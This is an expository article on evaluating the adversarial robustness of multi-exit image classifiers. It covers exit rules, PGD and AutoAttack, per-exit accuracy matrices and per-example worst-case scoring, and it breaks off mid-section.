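# Measuring the adversarial robustness of multi-exit neural networks: accuracy at each exit, averages and the choice of attack

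## What is a multi-exit network, and how is it attacked?

An ordinary image classifier passes every picture through all of its layers and produces one answer at the end. A multi-exit network is a neural network with extra classifiers partway through, so it can give its answer at several depths. Each point with a classifier is called an exit. An easy picture can leave at an early exit, which takes less computation. Like neural networks in general, a multi-exit network can be made to misclassify a picture by a very small, well-chosen change to it. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes, and it is usually measured as the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

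### Classifiers along the network

A deep image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called features. Early layers pick up fine detail, and later layers respond to the picture as a whole. A classifier at the end turns the last features into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A multi-exit network divides this stack into blocks and has a small classifier after each block.

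A network with three blocks has three exits, each with its own classifier. Exit 1 uses block 1, exit 2 uses blocks 1 and 2, and exit 3 uses all three. *NEO-KD* (Ham, Park and colleagues, 2023) calls each path from the input to an exit a submodel and writes the i-th submodel as θᵢ = [φ₁, …, φᵢ, wᵢ], where the φ are blocks and wᵢ is the classifier at that exit. All three submodels therefore share block 1 and its parameters.

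This sharing reduces computation. Three separate networks of increasing size would each have to compute the low-level features again, whereas moving from exit 1 to exit 2 requires only one more block and a small classifier. The sharing also makes the exits vulnerable together. As Ham and colleagues point out, a picture altered to fool one exit can lower the accuracy of all the others.

Exits save more computation when more of the pictures are easy. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, trained all exits together by minimising a weighted sum of their losses, and recorded where the test pictures left. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, 94.3% of the pictures left a small two-exit network at the first exit. The network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes,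 a three-exit version of a 110-layer network classified 41.5% of the pictures at the first exit and needed its full depth for 44.7%. It ran 1.9 times as fast and lost about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Some networks before BranchyNet also had classifiers in the middle, but used them only to help training and then discarded them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* that adding a single early classifier to a standard network could cut the accuracy of the final one by up to 7%, probably because training then shaped the early layers to suit the nearby classifier at the expense of the later one. Their architecture, MSDNet, computes coarse, whole-picture features from the first layer onward and connects each layer directly to all later ones. On CIFAR-100, a version of the picture set with 100 classes, it matched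 the accuracy of a 110-layer network with a tenth of the computation. MSDNet has since become a common test bed for work on robustness.

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) showed that exits can also be added to a network that someone else has already trained. They froze its parameters and trained only the new classifiers, which they placed at six points between 15% and 90% of the full computation. They also found that for up to about half of the ordinary pictures a network's final exit got wrong, at least one earlier exit had the right answer.

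Research on early exits continues and now extends to language models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, develop a theory of how well such networks generalize to new data, and report speed-ups of two to eight times in the field. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, note that large cloud platforms now offer one-click deployment of multi-exit models. They are concerned with privacy, because a dishonest provider could rig a model so that its response time reveals something about the user's picture.

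### Three ways of choosing the answer

A network with several exits needs an exit rule, a procedure that decides which exit's answer the user receives. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these rules into static, dynamic and random inference. To see how they differ, consider a made-up example in which a three-exit network tells cats, dogs and horses apart and is shown a picture of a cat. Exit 1 would give "cat" a probability of 0.55, "dog" 0.40 and "horse" 0.05. Exit 2 would give 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, and exit 3 would give 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01.

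Under dynamic inference, the network stops at the first exit that is confident enough. Suppose the threshold is a probability of 0.90 for the top class. The picture passes through block 1, but exit 1 reaches only 0.55, so the network runs block 2. Exit 2 reaches 0.93, so the network returns "cat" without running block 3. If exit 2 had also been below the threshold, the network would have returned exit 3's prediction regardless of its confidence.

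Confidence has more than one definition. MSDNet uses the highest probability, as in the example. BranchyNet uses the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an early study of attacks on multi-exit networks, also uses entropy. In the example the entropy is about 0.85 at exit 1 and 0.30 at exit 2, so a rule that stops below 0.5 would also stop at exit 2. Thresholds can differ between exits. For a four-exit network on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues compared the largest logit with thresholds of 6.33, 5.62 and 4.85 at the first three exits. They set the threshold at the last exit to minus one hundred million, which every picture passes.

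The thresholds control the trade-off between speed and depth. With six exits on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an average exit depth of 2.1 and a speed-up of 2.9 times under a lenient rule. Under a cautious rule, the average depth was 4.8 and the speed-up was 1.3 times. Many papers call dynamic inference "budgeted", after a setting described by Huang and colleagues in which an operator has a fixed amount of computation for a whole batch of pictures and sets the thresholds so that easy pictures leave more computation for hard ones.

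Static inference uses the same exit for every picture, or the mean of the logits from a fixed group of exits. If the choice is exit 3, the cat picture runs through all three blocks even though exit 2 would have been enough. Static inference is also commonly called "anytime" prediction, after the situation where an outside event, such as a deadline in a phone app, forces an answer at an unpredictable moment. The network then returns its latest answer. If time runs out just after exit 1, that answer is "cat" at 0.55. Studies test this setting one exit at a time, so Xu and colleagues count it as static.

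Random inference chooses the exit, or group of exits, by chance. If exits 2 and 3 are equally likely, the network may classify the same cat picture at exit 2 one time and at exit 3 the next. Xu and colleagues introduced this rule for their study because an attacker who cannot predict the choice will find it harder to target the right exit. They also used it as a simplified stand-in for dynamic inference.

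### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction, and they introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect, so an attacker has to compute the change. The problem is still open more than a decade later. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a typical example, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first.

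Let x be a picture that the network correctly assigns to class c. A valid picture z within distance ε of x is an adversarial example if the network assigns it to any class other than c. Studies of multi-exit networks mostly measure distance as the largest change to any single pixel value, and the customary limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Digital pictures store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can therefore move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

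The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the limit. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate how each pixel value affects the output of each exit. Hu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use this setting. Under random inference, the attacker also knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and may instead, for instance, submit pictures and observe the outputs. White-box access gives the attacker a generous advantage, but a defence that withstands it does not depend on keeping the model secret.

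### How an attacker finds one

An attack usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the cat example, the loss at exit 2 is −log 0.93, or about 0.07. If an altered picture lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.05, the loss rises to about 3.0. The attacker raises the loss by changing the picture, without changing the network parameters that training adjusted to lower it.

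Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, with a method now known as FGSM. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original picture.
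2. Calculate the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in its own direction, using only the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size.
4. Bring any value that has gone past the limit back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign ∇L), where L is the loss and Π the projection. For example, suppose a pixel has value 100 and may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, steps of α = 2 take it to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. PGD-20 means 20 such rounds.

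PGD can find adversarial examples but cannot prove that none exist, so the accuracy measured under PGD is an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack. The measured accuracy can vary widely with the attack used. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps.

Even with more rounds, PGD can stall if the step size is wrong. It can also fail when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to almost nothing and leaves the attack without a direction. In response, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack, presented in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as correct only if all four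 fail. They tested more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them accuracy was more than 10% lower than in earlier tests.

The main defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training pictures, the programme runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues write this as min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ stands for the parameters, δ for a change within the limit, y for the correct class and E for the average over the data. The network with the 45.8% score was trained this way. It is less accurate on ordinary pictures than the same architecture after normal training, which reaches 95.2%. Hu and colleagues extended the method to multi-exit networks by adding up the losses of all exits, on both the original and the altered pictures.

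In doing so, they met a difficulty that does not arise with a single-output network. Such a network has one loss for the attacker to raise and one answer to check, so fixing the limit and the attack algorithm gives one figure for accuracy under attack. With three exits, an attacker may target exit 1 while the exit rule returns the answer of exit 2, and the altered cat image may be classified as "dog" at exit 1 but still as "cat" at exit 2. For a network with K early exits and a final one, Hu and colleagues counted at least K + 3 accuracy figures: one for an attack on each exit and two for attacks that take all exits into account. A three-exit network therefore has at least five, and checking each exit's own answer under each of these five attacks gives fifteen.

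## What should count as adversarial accuracy when there are several outputs?

The fifteen accuracy figures for a three-exit network fit into a table with one row for each attack and one column for each reading exit, the exit at which the tester measures accuracy. The target exit is the exit whose loss the attack raises. Studies use "adversarial accuracy" for several parts of this table, and also for figures that cannot be calculated from the table alone.

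### The target-by-reading matrix

To fill in one row, the tester runs attack t on all N test pictures, sends each altered picture through the whole network and notes at every exit whether the answer is right. Let c(i, t, r) be 1 if exit r classifies picture i correctly after attack t, and 0 if it does not. The entry in row t and column r is then

A(t, r) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(i, t, r).

The matrix can also include rows for attacks that take all exits into account. The average attack raises the mean loss of all exits. The max-average attack runs every single-exit attack and keeps, for each picture, the altered version with the highest mean loss. The matrix below is a made-up example for a three-exit network and ten test pictures. An extra last column gives the accuracy of the answers that the exit rule returns to the user.

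| Target of the attack | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 20% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Exit 2 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Exit 3 | 70% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Average attack | 30% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Max-average attack | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

In the top row, the attack on exit 1 lowers that exit's accuracy to 20% but leaves exit 3's at 70%. The attack transfers poorly, meaning it rarely fools exits other than its target.

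### Measures of accuracy

Each row of the matrix shows the accuracy at every exit under one shared attack. Under the average attack, the exits score 30%, 40% and 50%, all on the same ten altered pictures. The diagonal shows the accuracy at each exit under the attack on that exit, which is 20%, 30% and 40%. These scores come from three different sets of altered pictures, and none of the five attacks lowers all the exits to those levels at once.

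The choice between a row and the diagonal depends on what the attacker knows. If an app always answers from exit 2 and the attacker knows this, the relevant accuracy is the diagonal entry, 30%. If a deadline determines the exit, and the attacker has to finalize the picture before knowing when the deadline will fall, a row describes the situation better.

The exit average is the unweighted mean of a row, which is 40% for the average attack. The worst exit is the row's lowest entry, 30%. Under random inference, the exit average is exactly the expected accuracy of a network that draws one of its exits with equal probability after the attacker has finalized the picture. This does not hold under dynamic inference, because the exits can handle very unequal shares of the pictures. BranchyNet's MNIST network classified most pictures at its first exit, but an exit average would give the second exit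 half the weight.

The remaining measures depend on which pictures each exit gets right, and the matrix contains only totals. For the average attack in the example, the full record might look like this:

| Picture | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit used | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 1 | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 3 | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | 2 | wrong |
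| 4 | wrong | right | right | 1 | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | 2 | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | right | 2 | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | right | 2 | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | wrong |

Only picture 1 is classified correctly by every exit (10%). Each of pictures 1 to 8 is classified correctly by at least one exit (80%). System accuracy, the accuracy of the answer that the exit rule returns, is 20%, because that answer is right only for pictures 1 and 5. This is lower than the accuracy of the worst exit. On six pictures, the rule returns a wrong answer although another exit has the right one.

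### Two published conventions

Hu and colleagues report an adversarial testing accuracy labelled "ATA (Branch1)", where a branch is an exit. The attack alters each picture to raise the loss of branch 1. The network then processes the altered picture under its usual exit rule, and ATA (Branch1) is the accuracy of the answers it returns, whichever exit they come from. It is a system accuracy and corresponds to the 50% at the end of the top row in the example.

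The tables in *NEO-KD* have columns headed 1, 2, 3 and "Average", where the numbers are reading exits. All the columns in a table use the same attack, stated in the caption as either max-average or average, and no exit rule is applied. The column headed 1 corresponds to the 30% in the example's average-attack row. In these tables, "average" is both the name of an attack and the heading for the mean over the exits.

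In the example, the accuracy of exit 1 under an attack on exit 1 is 20%, which neither figure measures. Papers could therefore report 20%, 30% or 50% as the adversarial accuracy for "exit 1" of the same network. A difference of that size between two papers need not mean that one network is more robust.

Ham and colleagues also published a full matrix, for networks with seven exits on CIFAR-100. As above, its rows are target exits and its columns are reading exits, but its entries are attack success rates instead of accuracies, measured only on the test pictures that all seven exits classify correctly before the attack. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the entry in row 1 and column 7 is 12.89%, so the attack on exit 1 left exit 7 correct on about 87% of these pictures.

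That 87% is exit 7's accuracy on only the test pictures that all seven exits classified correctly before the attack. If those pictures made up 40% of the test set, they would contribute about 35 percentage points to exit 7's accuracy on the whole set. The other 60% could add anything from 0 to 60 points, because exit 7 may be right on pictures that some other exit gets wrong. The restriction makes sense for studying transfer, since an attack cannot fool an exit that was already wrong. But nobody can convert the success rates into ordinary adversarial accuracies without results for the excluded pictures.

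### How far system accuracy can differ from the exits' accuracy

For a rule that picks one exit, there is a simple pair of limits:

share with all exits right ≤ system accuracy ≤ share with at least one exit right.

The proof uses one fixed attack, so all three quantities refer to the same altered pictures. On each picture, an exit scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The smallest score is 1 only if all exits are right, and the largest is 1 if at least one exit is right. The rule returns the answer of one of the exits, so the score of that answer lies between the smallest and the largest. Averaging over all pictures gives the inequality.

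The proof holds whatever rule is used to choose the exit, even if the attack changes the network's confidence and so moves the picture to a different exit. But it requires the same attack throughout. The share of pictures that every exit classifies correctly under the average attack does not limit system accuracy under an attack on exit 1.

The gap between these limits depends on how much the exits' mistakes overlap. Suppose two exits are each right on 50 of 100 altered pictures. If they are right on the same 50, both limits are 50%, and so is the system accuracy under every possible rule. If they are right on opposite halves, exactly one exit is right on each picture, so system accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%.

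With an ordinary confidence threshold, two exits that are each 50% accurate can give a system accuracy of 0% or 100%. Suppose exit 1 is wrong on pictures 1 to 50 and right on pictures 51 to 100, exit 2 is the reverse, and the network stops at exit 1 if its confidence is at least 0.90. If exit 1 has a confidence of 0.95 where it is wrong and 0.60 where it is right, the network returns exit 1's wrong answers and passes the other pictures to exit 2, which gets them wrong too, so system accuracy is 0%. If the two confidence values are swapped, the network returns exit 1's right answers and passes the other pictures to exit 2, which gets them right, so system accuracy is 100%. The exit average and the worst-exit accuracy are 50% in both cases.

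Published accuracies for single exits narrow the range of possible system accuracies only when they are high. The share of pictures that at least one exit gets wrong cannot exceed the sum of the exits' error rates. For the NEO-KD network on MNIST, whose three exits score 86.17%, 96.92% and 97.42% under the average attack, that sum is 19.49%. All three exits are therefore right on at least 80.51% of the pictures, and any rule that picks one exit must score at least that much. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies are 41.67%, 45.38% and 45.54%. The error rates add up to more than 100%, and so do the accuracies, so these figures allow any system accuracy from 0% to 100%. The extremes are unlikely because the exits share layers and probably fail on many of the same pictures, but the table does not show how much their mistakes overlap.

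The upper limit can fail when a network combines exits instead of picking one. In Ham and colleagues' budgeted setting, the final prediction combines the selected exit with all earlier ones. For a picture of a cat, exit 1 might give "cat" 0.45, "dog" 0.50 and "horse" 0.05, while exit 2 gives them 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. Exit 1 answers "dog" and exit 2 answers "horse", so both are wrong, but the mean probabilities are 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, so the combined answer is "cat". The lower limit still holds under averaging, because if the correct class has the highest score at every exit, it also has the highest mean score, whichever exits the network combines.

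### Combining several attacks

Each row of the matrix describes one attack, but an attacker can try several on each picture and use whichever works. There are two ways to score a network against a set of attacks. The lowest single-attack score is the accuracy under the one attack that causes the most errors over the whole test set. The per-example worst case counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack in the set.

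The per-example worst case is never above the lowest single-attack score, because every picture that survives all the attacks also survives the most damaging one. The two scores are equal only if the most damaging attack succeeds on every picture where any other attack succeeds.

The gap between the lowest single-attack score and the per-example worst case can be as large as the lowest single-attack score. If one attack fools the network on pictures 1 to 50 of a set of 100, and another fools it on pictures 51 to 100, accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the lowest single-attack score is 50%. The per-example worst case is 0%, because the network misclassifies every picture under one attack or the other. If both attacks fool the network on the same 50 pictures, the lowest single-attack score and the per-example worst case are both 50%.

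For a multi-exit network, the tester also has to decide which answer must stay correct under every attack. If it is the answer that the exit rule returns, the result is a per-example worst case for system accuracy. In the ten-picture example, the average attack gives the lowest score in the last column, 20%, because only pictures 1 and 5 are still classified correctly. If the attack on exit 2 makes the network return a wrong answer for picture 5, the per-example worst case falls to 10%, even though that attack alone leaves accuracy at 40%. For accuracy read at a single exit, the same calculation uses the per-picture results behind that exit's column. The versions of each picture tested should also include the unaltered one, since it lies within the permitted distance of itself.

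If the exit rule is deterministic, a white-box attacker can achieve this score in practice by running every altered version through the network and submitting one that works. If the exit is chosen at random, testing with one draw per attack can understate accuracy. Suppose that, after each of two attacks, the network chooses between one right exit and one wrong exit with equal probability, for every picture. Its expected accuracy is 50% under either attack. A tester who makes one draw per attack and requires both answers to be right will get about 25%, partly because each picture has two chances to draw the wrong exit. A better procedure is to calculate the probability of a right answer after each attack, take the lower probability for each picture, and average those. This calculation is exact when there are only a few exits and their probabilities are known.

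Croce and Hein took a similar approach to the randomized networks in their tests of AutoAttack. They ran each network five times and used, for each picture, the attack that did best on average over the five runs. Choosing the best of several noisy averages can still make a network look slightly weaker than it is, though much less than relying on a single draw would.

In their results for networks with one output, the per-example worst case over the four attacks was within 0.3 percentage points of the lowest single-attack score for most of the deterministic networks. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, it was 44.04%, against 44.28% for the strongest single attack. Some gaps were larger. Taking the per-example worst case lowered accuracy from 20.44% to 18.50% for one CIFAR-10 network, from 29.10% to 26.93% for another, and from 30.1% to 26.3% for a randomized one.

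These small gaps may not carry over to multi-exit networks. The attacks in AutoAttack use different methods to change the same single answer. Attacks on different exits have different objectives, and could easily succeed on different pictures where transfer between exits is weak. A tester has to record the result for each picture to find out, because two networks with identical matrices can have very different per-example scores.

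### Guidance on per-example scoring

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend the per-example score directly. In their notation, a tester should report

mean over x of min over a of f(a(x)),

and not

min over a of mean over x of f(a(x)),

where x is an input, a is an attack and a(x) is the altered input. They call the result an attack success rate, but the minimum makes sense only if f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a true success rate, the minimum over attacks becomes a maximum.

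The order of the operations follows from what robustness means. One of the definitions in the same paper is the worst-case loss, E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum covers all permitted changes to one input and the average comes afterwards. The accuracy version asks what share of inputs would survive every permitted change. No tester can try every change, but the measurable scores have a fixed order:

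true worst-case accuracy ≤ per-example worst case ≤ lowest single-attack score ≤ mean score over attacks.

The per-example worst case is therefore the closest of the three to the true adversarial accuracy, however many attacks the tester has run. Adding an attack can only lower the worst-case figure or leave it unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the worst single attack often comes very close to the per-example score, which agrees with most of the AutoAttack results. They put the formula in a list of pitfalls that concern only some evaluations. But in their list of common severe flaws, they also advise testers to compare attacks example by example when checking that attacks tailored to a defence do better than the others. They also prefer the per-example score because, without it, a comparison can end with defence A stronger against attack X and defence B stronger against attack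 Y. That does little to show which defence is better, especially if X is a weak attack. This outcome is more likely with multi-exit networks, since one may do better when the attacker targets exit 1 and another when the attacker targets exit 3. Scoring each picture over all the attacks gives a single ranking, provided that the attacker faces the same limits against both networks.

Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little. PGD, for instance, differs from the older BIM method only in starting from a random point. Attacks can vary in both the exit they target and the algorithm they use, and a test that varies only one of these may miss pictures on which varying the other would fool the network. Networks with more exits can also face more attacks. With one attack per exit plus the average and max-average attacks, a three-exit network faces five attacks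 and a seven-exit network faces nine. The seven-exit network then has more chances to fail on each picture, so its score may be closer to its true worst case than the three-exit network's.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, explains the problem with averaging over attacks. DEEPSEC was a platform for comparing attacks and defences, and its tables highlighted the defence with the highest average score across all attacks. On CIFAR-10 that was NAT, although earlier tests with attacks aimed at each defence had found NAT less accurate than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The average is misleading because it assumes that an attacker picks an attack at random, when a real attacker would pick one that works.

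This objection does not apply in the same way to an average over exits. The attacker chooses the row of the matrix, so taking the worst case over rows is justified. The exit rule or an outside event determines the column, so taking the worst case over columns assumes that the attacker can also steer the picture to the weakest exit, which is true of only some systems. Averaging over exits instead assumes that every exit is equally likely. System accuracy needs neither assumption, because it is measured at the exit the network actually used.

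Carlini also found that DEEPSEC had calculated success rates on different sets of pictures. One attack, LLC, appeared to succeed 39% of the time against a defence, while a much stronger version, ILLC, appeared to succeed only 16.3% of the time. DEEPSEC had calculated the LLC figure on 134 pictures that had already fooled an undefended network, and the ILLC figure on all 1,000. The same problem can arise with matrices that include only pictures that all exits classify correctly before the attack. If each network has its own subset, a lower success rate may partly reflect easier pictures.

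Croce and Hein built per-example scoring into AutoAttack, which they proposed as a minimum test for new defences. They combined different attacks because an attack that works well on most networks may fail badly on a particular one, and because attacks with similar overall scores may succeed on different images. AutoAttack does not specify which exit's loss to raise or which exit's answer to check, so anyone applying it to a multi-exit network must choose both first.

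## How does the result depend on which exits the attack targets?

An attack algorithm such as PGD works by raising a loss, and a multi-exit network has one loss per exit, so the attacker must choose which exits to target. This choice can greatly change the measured accuracy. Hu and colleagues, who first studied attacks on multi-exit networks, measured one seven-exit network's accuracy at 42.74% when the attack targeted the last exit and 5.58% when it targeted the second.

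### Three attack forms

Hu and colleagues separate the form of an attack from its algorithm. The form is the quantity the attacker maximises, either the loss of one exit or some combination of losses. The algorithm is the procedure used to maximise it, such as FGSM or PGD. Any algorithm can be used with any form, so the name "PGD-20" doesn't specify which exits' losses an attack on a multi-exit network maximises.

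Let ℓᵢ(x′) be the cross-entropy loss of exit i on an altered picture x′, let N be the number of exits, and let B(x) be the set of all pictures within the limit ε of the original picture x. The three forms are:

- Single attack on exit i: xᵢ = argmax over x′ in B(x) of ℓᵢ(x′)
- Average attack: x_avg = argmax over x′ in B(x) of (1/N) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′)
- Max-average attack: x_max = xₘ, where m = argmax over i of (1/N) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(xᵢ)

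A single attack with PGD works as it does on an ordinary network, except that it uses the loss at exit i and doesn't use the layers beyond that exit. The average attack runs the image through the whole network at every step, adds up the losses of all exits and follows the gradient of the sum. The max-average attack runs PGD once for each exit, passes each altered image through the whole network and keeps the one with the highest mean loss. With N exits, it therefore takes N times as many PGD runs as the average attack. It may keep the version aimed at exit 1 for one image and the version aimed at exit 3 for another.

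The losses below are invented examples for a three-exit network that tells cats from dogs. With two classes, an exit is wrong when it gives the correct class a probability below one half, which means a loss above 0.69.

| Target of the single attack | Loss at exit 1 | Loss at exit 2 | Loss at exit 3 | Mean loss | Exits fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Exit 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
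| Exit 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2 |

The max-average attack keeps the version aimed at exit 3 because it has the highest mean, 1.9. Exit 1 still classifies that version correctly, whereas all three exits would have misclassified the version aimed at exit 2.

If PGD always found the true maximum, the average attack would reach a mean loss at least as high as the max-average attack does, because it can use any permitted picture, including the N versions the max-average attack chooses from. But PGD may miss the maximum, and the table shows that a higher mean loss does not necessarily mean more mistakes.

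### One network under nine attacks

Hu and colleagues wanted a network that was accurate on ordinary images, robust under attack and efficient to run. They added early exits to three existing networks: two to a small network for MNIST, six to ResNet-38 for CIFAR-10, and two to the compact MobileNetV2, also for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation limit was 8/255 and the step size 2/255, with 10 rounds of PGD in training and 20 in testing. On MNIST, the limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a step size of 0.01 and 40 rounds in both training and testing.

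Hu and colleagues trained four versions of each network. They trained one only on ordinary images, and the other three also on images altered by, respectively, a single attack on the last exit, the average attack and the max-average attack. They also tried training against single attacks on the earlier exits, but left out those results because they were much worse.

Each network then faced all three forms of attack, which makes nine attacks for the seven-exit ResNet-38. The figures below are system accuracies.

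| Attack at test time | Trained against attacks on the last exit | Trained against the average attack | Trained against the max-average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 12.02% | 71.56% | 69.71% |
| Exit 2 | 5.58% | 66.67% | 63.11% |
| Exit 3 | 42.73% | 60.65% | 60.72% |
| Exit 4 | 34.95% | 50.17% | 47.82% |
| Exit 5 | 41.77% | 44.83% | 45.53% |
| Exit 6 | 41.68% | 45.83% | 44.12% |
| Exit 7 (last) | 42.74% | 47.52% | 49.82% |
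| Average | 9.14% | 42.09% | 43.32% |
| Max-average | 7.15% | 40.53% | 43.43% |

The version trained only on ordinary pictures is missing from the table because no attack left it above 0.13%.

The network in the first column scores 42.74% when the attack targets only the last exit, about the same as an ordinary single-exit ResNet-38 after adversarial training (42.29%). A white-box attacker would target exit 2 instead, which reduces the score to 5.58%. The mean over the nine attacks is about 26.4%, but five of the scores are above 34% and four are below 13%.

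The exit rule accounts for much of the damage. This network had learned to withstand attacks on its last exit, but this gave exits 1 and 2 little protection against attacks aimed at them. An attack on exit 2 raises the loss there, and a very high loss means the exit is confident in a wrong class. Its entropy is then low, so the network stops and returns the wrong answer without running the later, better-defended exits. Hu and colleagues plotted where the altered pictures left the network and found that many left through the less-defended exits.

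For this network, attacking one well-chosen exit did more damage than either attack that takes all exits into account. The most damaging attack differed in the other two networks trained against attacks on the last exit. The MNIST network's accuracy fell to 60.50% when the attack targeted exit 1, compared with 96.70% when it targeted the last exit. MobileNetV2 did worst under the average attack, at 35.20%, compared with 46.69% under the last-exit attack. A tester using only one of the three forms of attack would have missed the lowest score for at least one of the networks.

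Training against the average or max-average attack closes most of the gap. The lowest score for ResNet-38 rises from 5.58% to 40.53% with average training and 43.32% with max-average training. Attacks on the early exits now do the least damage, and attacks that combine all exits do the most.

### Does the multi-exit network win on robustness?

Hu and colleagues claim that their networks beat the single-exit originals on accuracy, robustness and efficiency. They take the lowest score over all attacks as the measure of robustness. With max-average training, the comparison looks like this:

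| Network | Ordinary pictures, multi-exit / single-exit | Under attack, multi-exit / single-exit | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 99.52% / 99.49% | 96.43% / 96.31% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-38 | 83.79% / 83.62% | 43.32% / 42.29% | 27.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.91% / 84.42% | 46.99% / 46.92% | 30.0% |

The networks save a lot of computation but gain only a little robustness. Both test sets contain 10,000 pictures, so the lead in accuracy under attack amounts to 103 pictures for ResNet-38, 12 for the MNIST network and 7 for MobileNetV2.

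These leads depend on scoring each attack over the whole test set and taking the lowest score. They could disappear under a per-example worst case, which counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The multi-exit ResNet-38 classified 4,332 pictures correctly under the average attack. If it misclassifies 104 of them, about one in 42, under any of the other eight attacks, its score drops below that of the single-exit network. MobileNetV2 classified 4,699 pictures correctly under the attack on the last exit and 4,700 under the average attack, and losing 8 of the 4,699 is enough to erase its lead. It therefore keeps its lead only if the two groups of pictures are almost identical, which is unlikely because the attacks have different targets.

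However, the single-exit networks had an easier test, facing one PGD attack while the multi-exit ResNet-38 faced nine. Running PGD nine times from different random starting points against the single-exit network, and scoring it per example too, would also lower its measured accuracy. That accuracy would probably drop less than the multi-exit network's, because repeated runs on the same loss tend to fool the same pictures. If the two networks ended up about equally robust, the multi-exit network would still need less computation, but the paper would have shown an advantage on two measures and a tie on the third.

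In another of the paper's tests, which uses FGSM, the multi-exit ResNet-38 has no lead over the single-exit network. Its lowest score is 51.05%, under the attack on exit 6, and the single-exit network scores 51.11%. If the test had included only the attack on the last exit, the average attack and the max-average attack, the multi-exit network's lowest score would have been 52.40%, and it would have appeared 1.29 points more accurate than the single-exit network.

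The choice between the average and max-average attacks can also reverse a ranking. In *NEO-KD*, Ham and colleagues compare adversarial training with and without knowledge distillation, in which one classifier learns to copy the output probabilities of another. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a method that teaches the last exit to treat altered pictures like the originals had a higher exit average than plain adversarial training under the max-average attack (30.89% against 30.45%) but a lower one under the average attack (24.71% against 25.58%). On the smaller Tiny-ImageNet, a method that teaches the earlier exits to copy the last one trailed plain adversarial training by 1.1 points under the max-average attack and led by 0.7 under the average attack. These differences are too small to settle which method is better, but a paper that used only one of the attacks would have reported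 a clear ranking without showing that it depends on the attack.

### What the average attack maximises

After max-average training, MobileNetV2 was more accurate under the max-average attack (50.18%) than under the single attack on its last exit (46.99%), even though the max-average attack produced a higher mean loss. For each picture, the max-average attack selects from a set of versions that includes the one aimed at the last exit, and it selects a different version only if the mean loss is higher.

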